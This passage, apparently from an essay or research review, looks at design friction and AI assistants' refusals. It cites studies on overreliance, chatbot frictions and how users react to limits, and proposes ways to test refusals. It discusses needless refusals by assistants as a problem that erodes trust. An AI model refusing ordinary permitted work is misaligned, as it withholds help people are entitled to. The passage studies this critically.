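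With four games per person, that difference rests on roughly two dozen wins, so its size is very uncertain. More direct evidence that the pause helped comes from moves that players cancelled at the pop-up and replaced. In 66 such cases, the new move was better 30 times, equally good 21 times and worse 15 times.

People also misjudge which kind of friction helps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 214 people. Some looked for hidden assumptions in an AI's plan for a piece of writing, while others considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, but users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two may have been no better than using neither.

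Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles to using a chatbot on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six took more time and work but made people feel that the writing was more their own. The obstacles were useful when the effort went into the task and a nuisance when it went into managing the interface. Chen and Gero had also considered long waits for each answer, but rejected them because they might feel punitive.

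A useful pause for the man with the sinus infection might therefore be a question, such as how long he has had symptoms, instead of a loading icon. The right amount of friction also depends on how much time people have. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reviews research in which having AI help from the start improved critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time.

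None of these experiments tested whether practice makes people more willing to accept such steps. They also concern how people use advice, and learning to question an assistant's answers may not make someone more willing to accept its refusals.

### Saying what the assistant won't do

Users and mental health professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted assistants to explain their limits before a conversation became personal. One professional compared this with telling new patients that she must act if they seem likely to kill themselves. Another wanted something like a medicine label that included signs that the tool was starting to do harm. The researchers had shown everyone a list of possible design changes, which may have prompted some of this support. They did not test whether explaining limits in advance makes refusals easier to accept.

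The zone of tolerance suggests that lowering expectations could help people accept friction, because people who predict less help should accept a lower minimum. But if satisfaction is S = (a − b)E + bP, where E is expectations and P is performance, the effect depends on which weight is larger. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, lowering expectations from 90 to 60 raises satisfaction by 9 points for the same service. With the weights swapped, the same change lowers satisfaction by 9 points.

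A general warning that the assistant is limited could therefore backfire, as the discouraging product page did in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. A specific notice seems safer. For example, an assistant could say that it will explain how antibiotics work but won't help anyone get them without a prescription. This lowers expectations only for the request it will refuse.

The service model also makes predictions about when and how to refuse:

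- A refusal should go down better before someone has put effort into describing their symptoms than afterwards.
- Needless refusals, like other mistakes by a provider, should make users less willing to accept the justified ones, so removing them should help protect the rest.
- Blaming a rule outside the provider's control should soften a refusal, at least when the rule really is the reason.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on refusals by AI. The second is the most valuable, because removing mistaken refusals is worthwhile even if it doesn't increase tolerance.

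Keeping refusals rare may also help people listen to the reasons for them, since in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations clearly helped only when refusals were few. Developers can also vary the appearance of warnings, which slowed the decline in caution in the app-store experiment. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, the researcher Renée Gosline advises organisations to change their friction points over time, because people soon stop noticing them. But a new colour only makes people look at a warning, so if most warnings are irrelevant, it will take up more of their attention without making them safer.

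### Should assistants set polite limits?

Gu and colleagues want assistants to model the behaviour that people expect of each other. They make five proposals:

1. Stay neutral and not subservient, even when users issue blunt commands.
2. Answer demeaning or exploitative requests with calm firmness, instead of silently complying.
3. Point out the norm when a request is uncivil.
4. Be respectful without flattering users or agreeing without good reason.
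5. Make clear when the user is dealing with a machine and when with a person, especially when a chatbot hands a conversation over to a human.

In Harrell and Traeger's games, people cooperated more with other people after playing with a tit-for-tat partner, which punished defection, than after playing with one that always cooperated. This is some indirect evidence that a partner that sets limits may be better practice for dealing with people than one that accepts anything. But retaliating in a game is very different from politely objecting to a rude message.

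The second and third proposals add friction, so they have to pass the same test as any other safeguard. It is uncertain how much harm they might prevent, because the evidence that curtness towards AI carries over to people is weak. They would burden anyone who writes bluntly, including people in distress or working in a second language. Being corrected could also make users feel pushed around and become more stubborn. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could have unintended effects and need careful experiments. They suggest comparing models trained to be deferential with models that set limits, and tracking how users treat other people.

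The fifth proposal would be easy to carry out and deals directly with spillover. When a pharmacy's chatbot passes a customer to a pharmacist, it could tell the customer that the pharmacist will check whether the medicine is suitable and may decline to supply it. The customer would then have a reason to set aside the expectations formed while using the chatbot.

### Pleasanter refusals and better ones

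Many remedies make a refusal easier to accept without making it more justified. Vague partial answers can do this, and so can letting people give their opinion when it can no longer change the decision. An insurer could use the same techniques to reduce complaints about claims it should have paid.

Other remedies can improve the decision about whether to refuse. Some users told Tang and colleagues that they wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before it refused. A professional who read about a chatbot declining to say where to find methamphetamine would first have asked what the person was trying to achieve. Such a question may reveal a harmless purpose, or a need that the assistant can meet safely. People with bad intentions can lie in reply, so asking works best when an honest answer would change what help is appropriate and a lie would not get them anything dangerous.

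A right of appeal also improves decisions if someone with the power to change the outcome reads the appeals. To test whether a new way of refusing is better or only more pleasant, a provider can have reviewers judge random samples of refusals from before and after the change, without seeing how users reacted. If complaints fall but the share of needless refusals stays the same, the provider has only made people less likely to object. The samples should include refusals that nobody complained about, because people with nowhere else to go may have accepted them.
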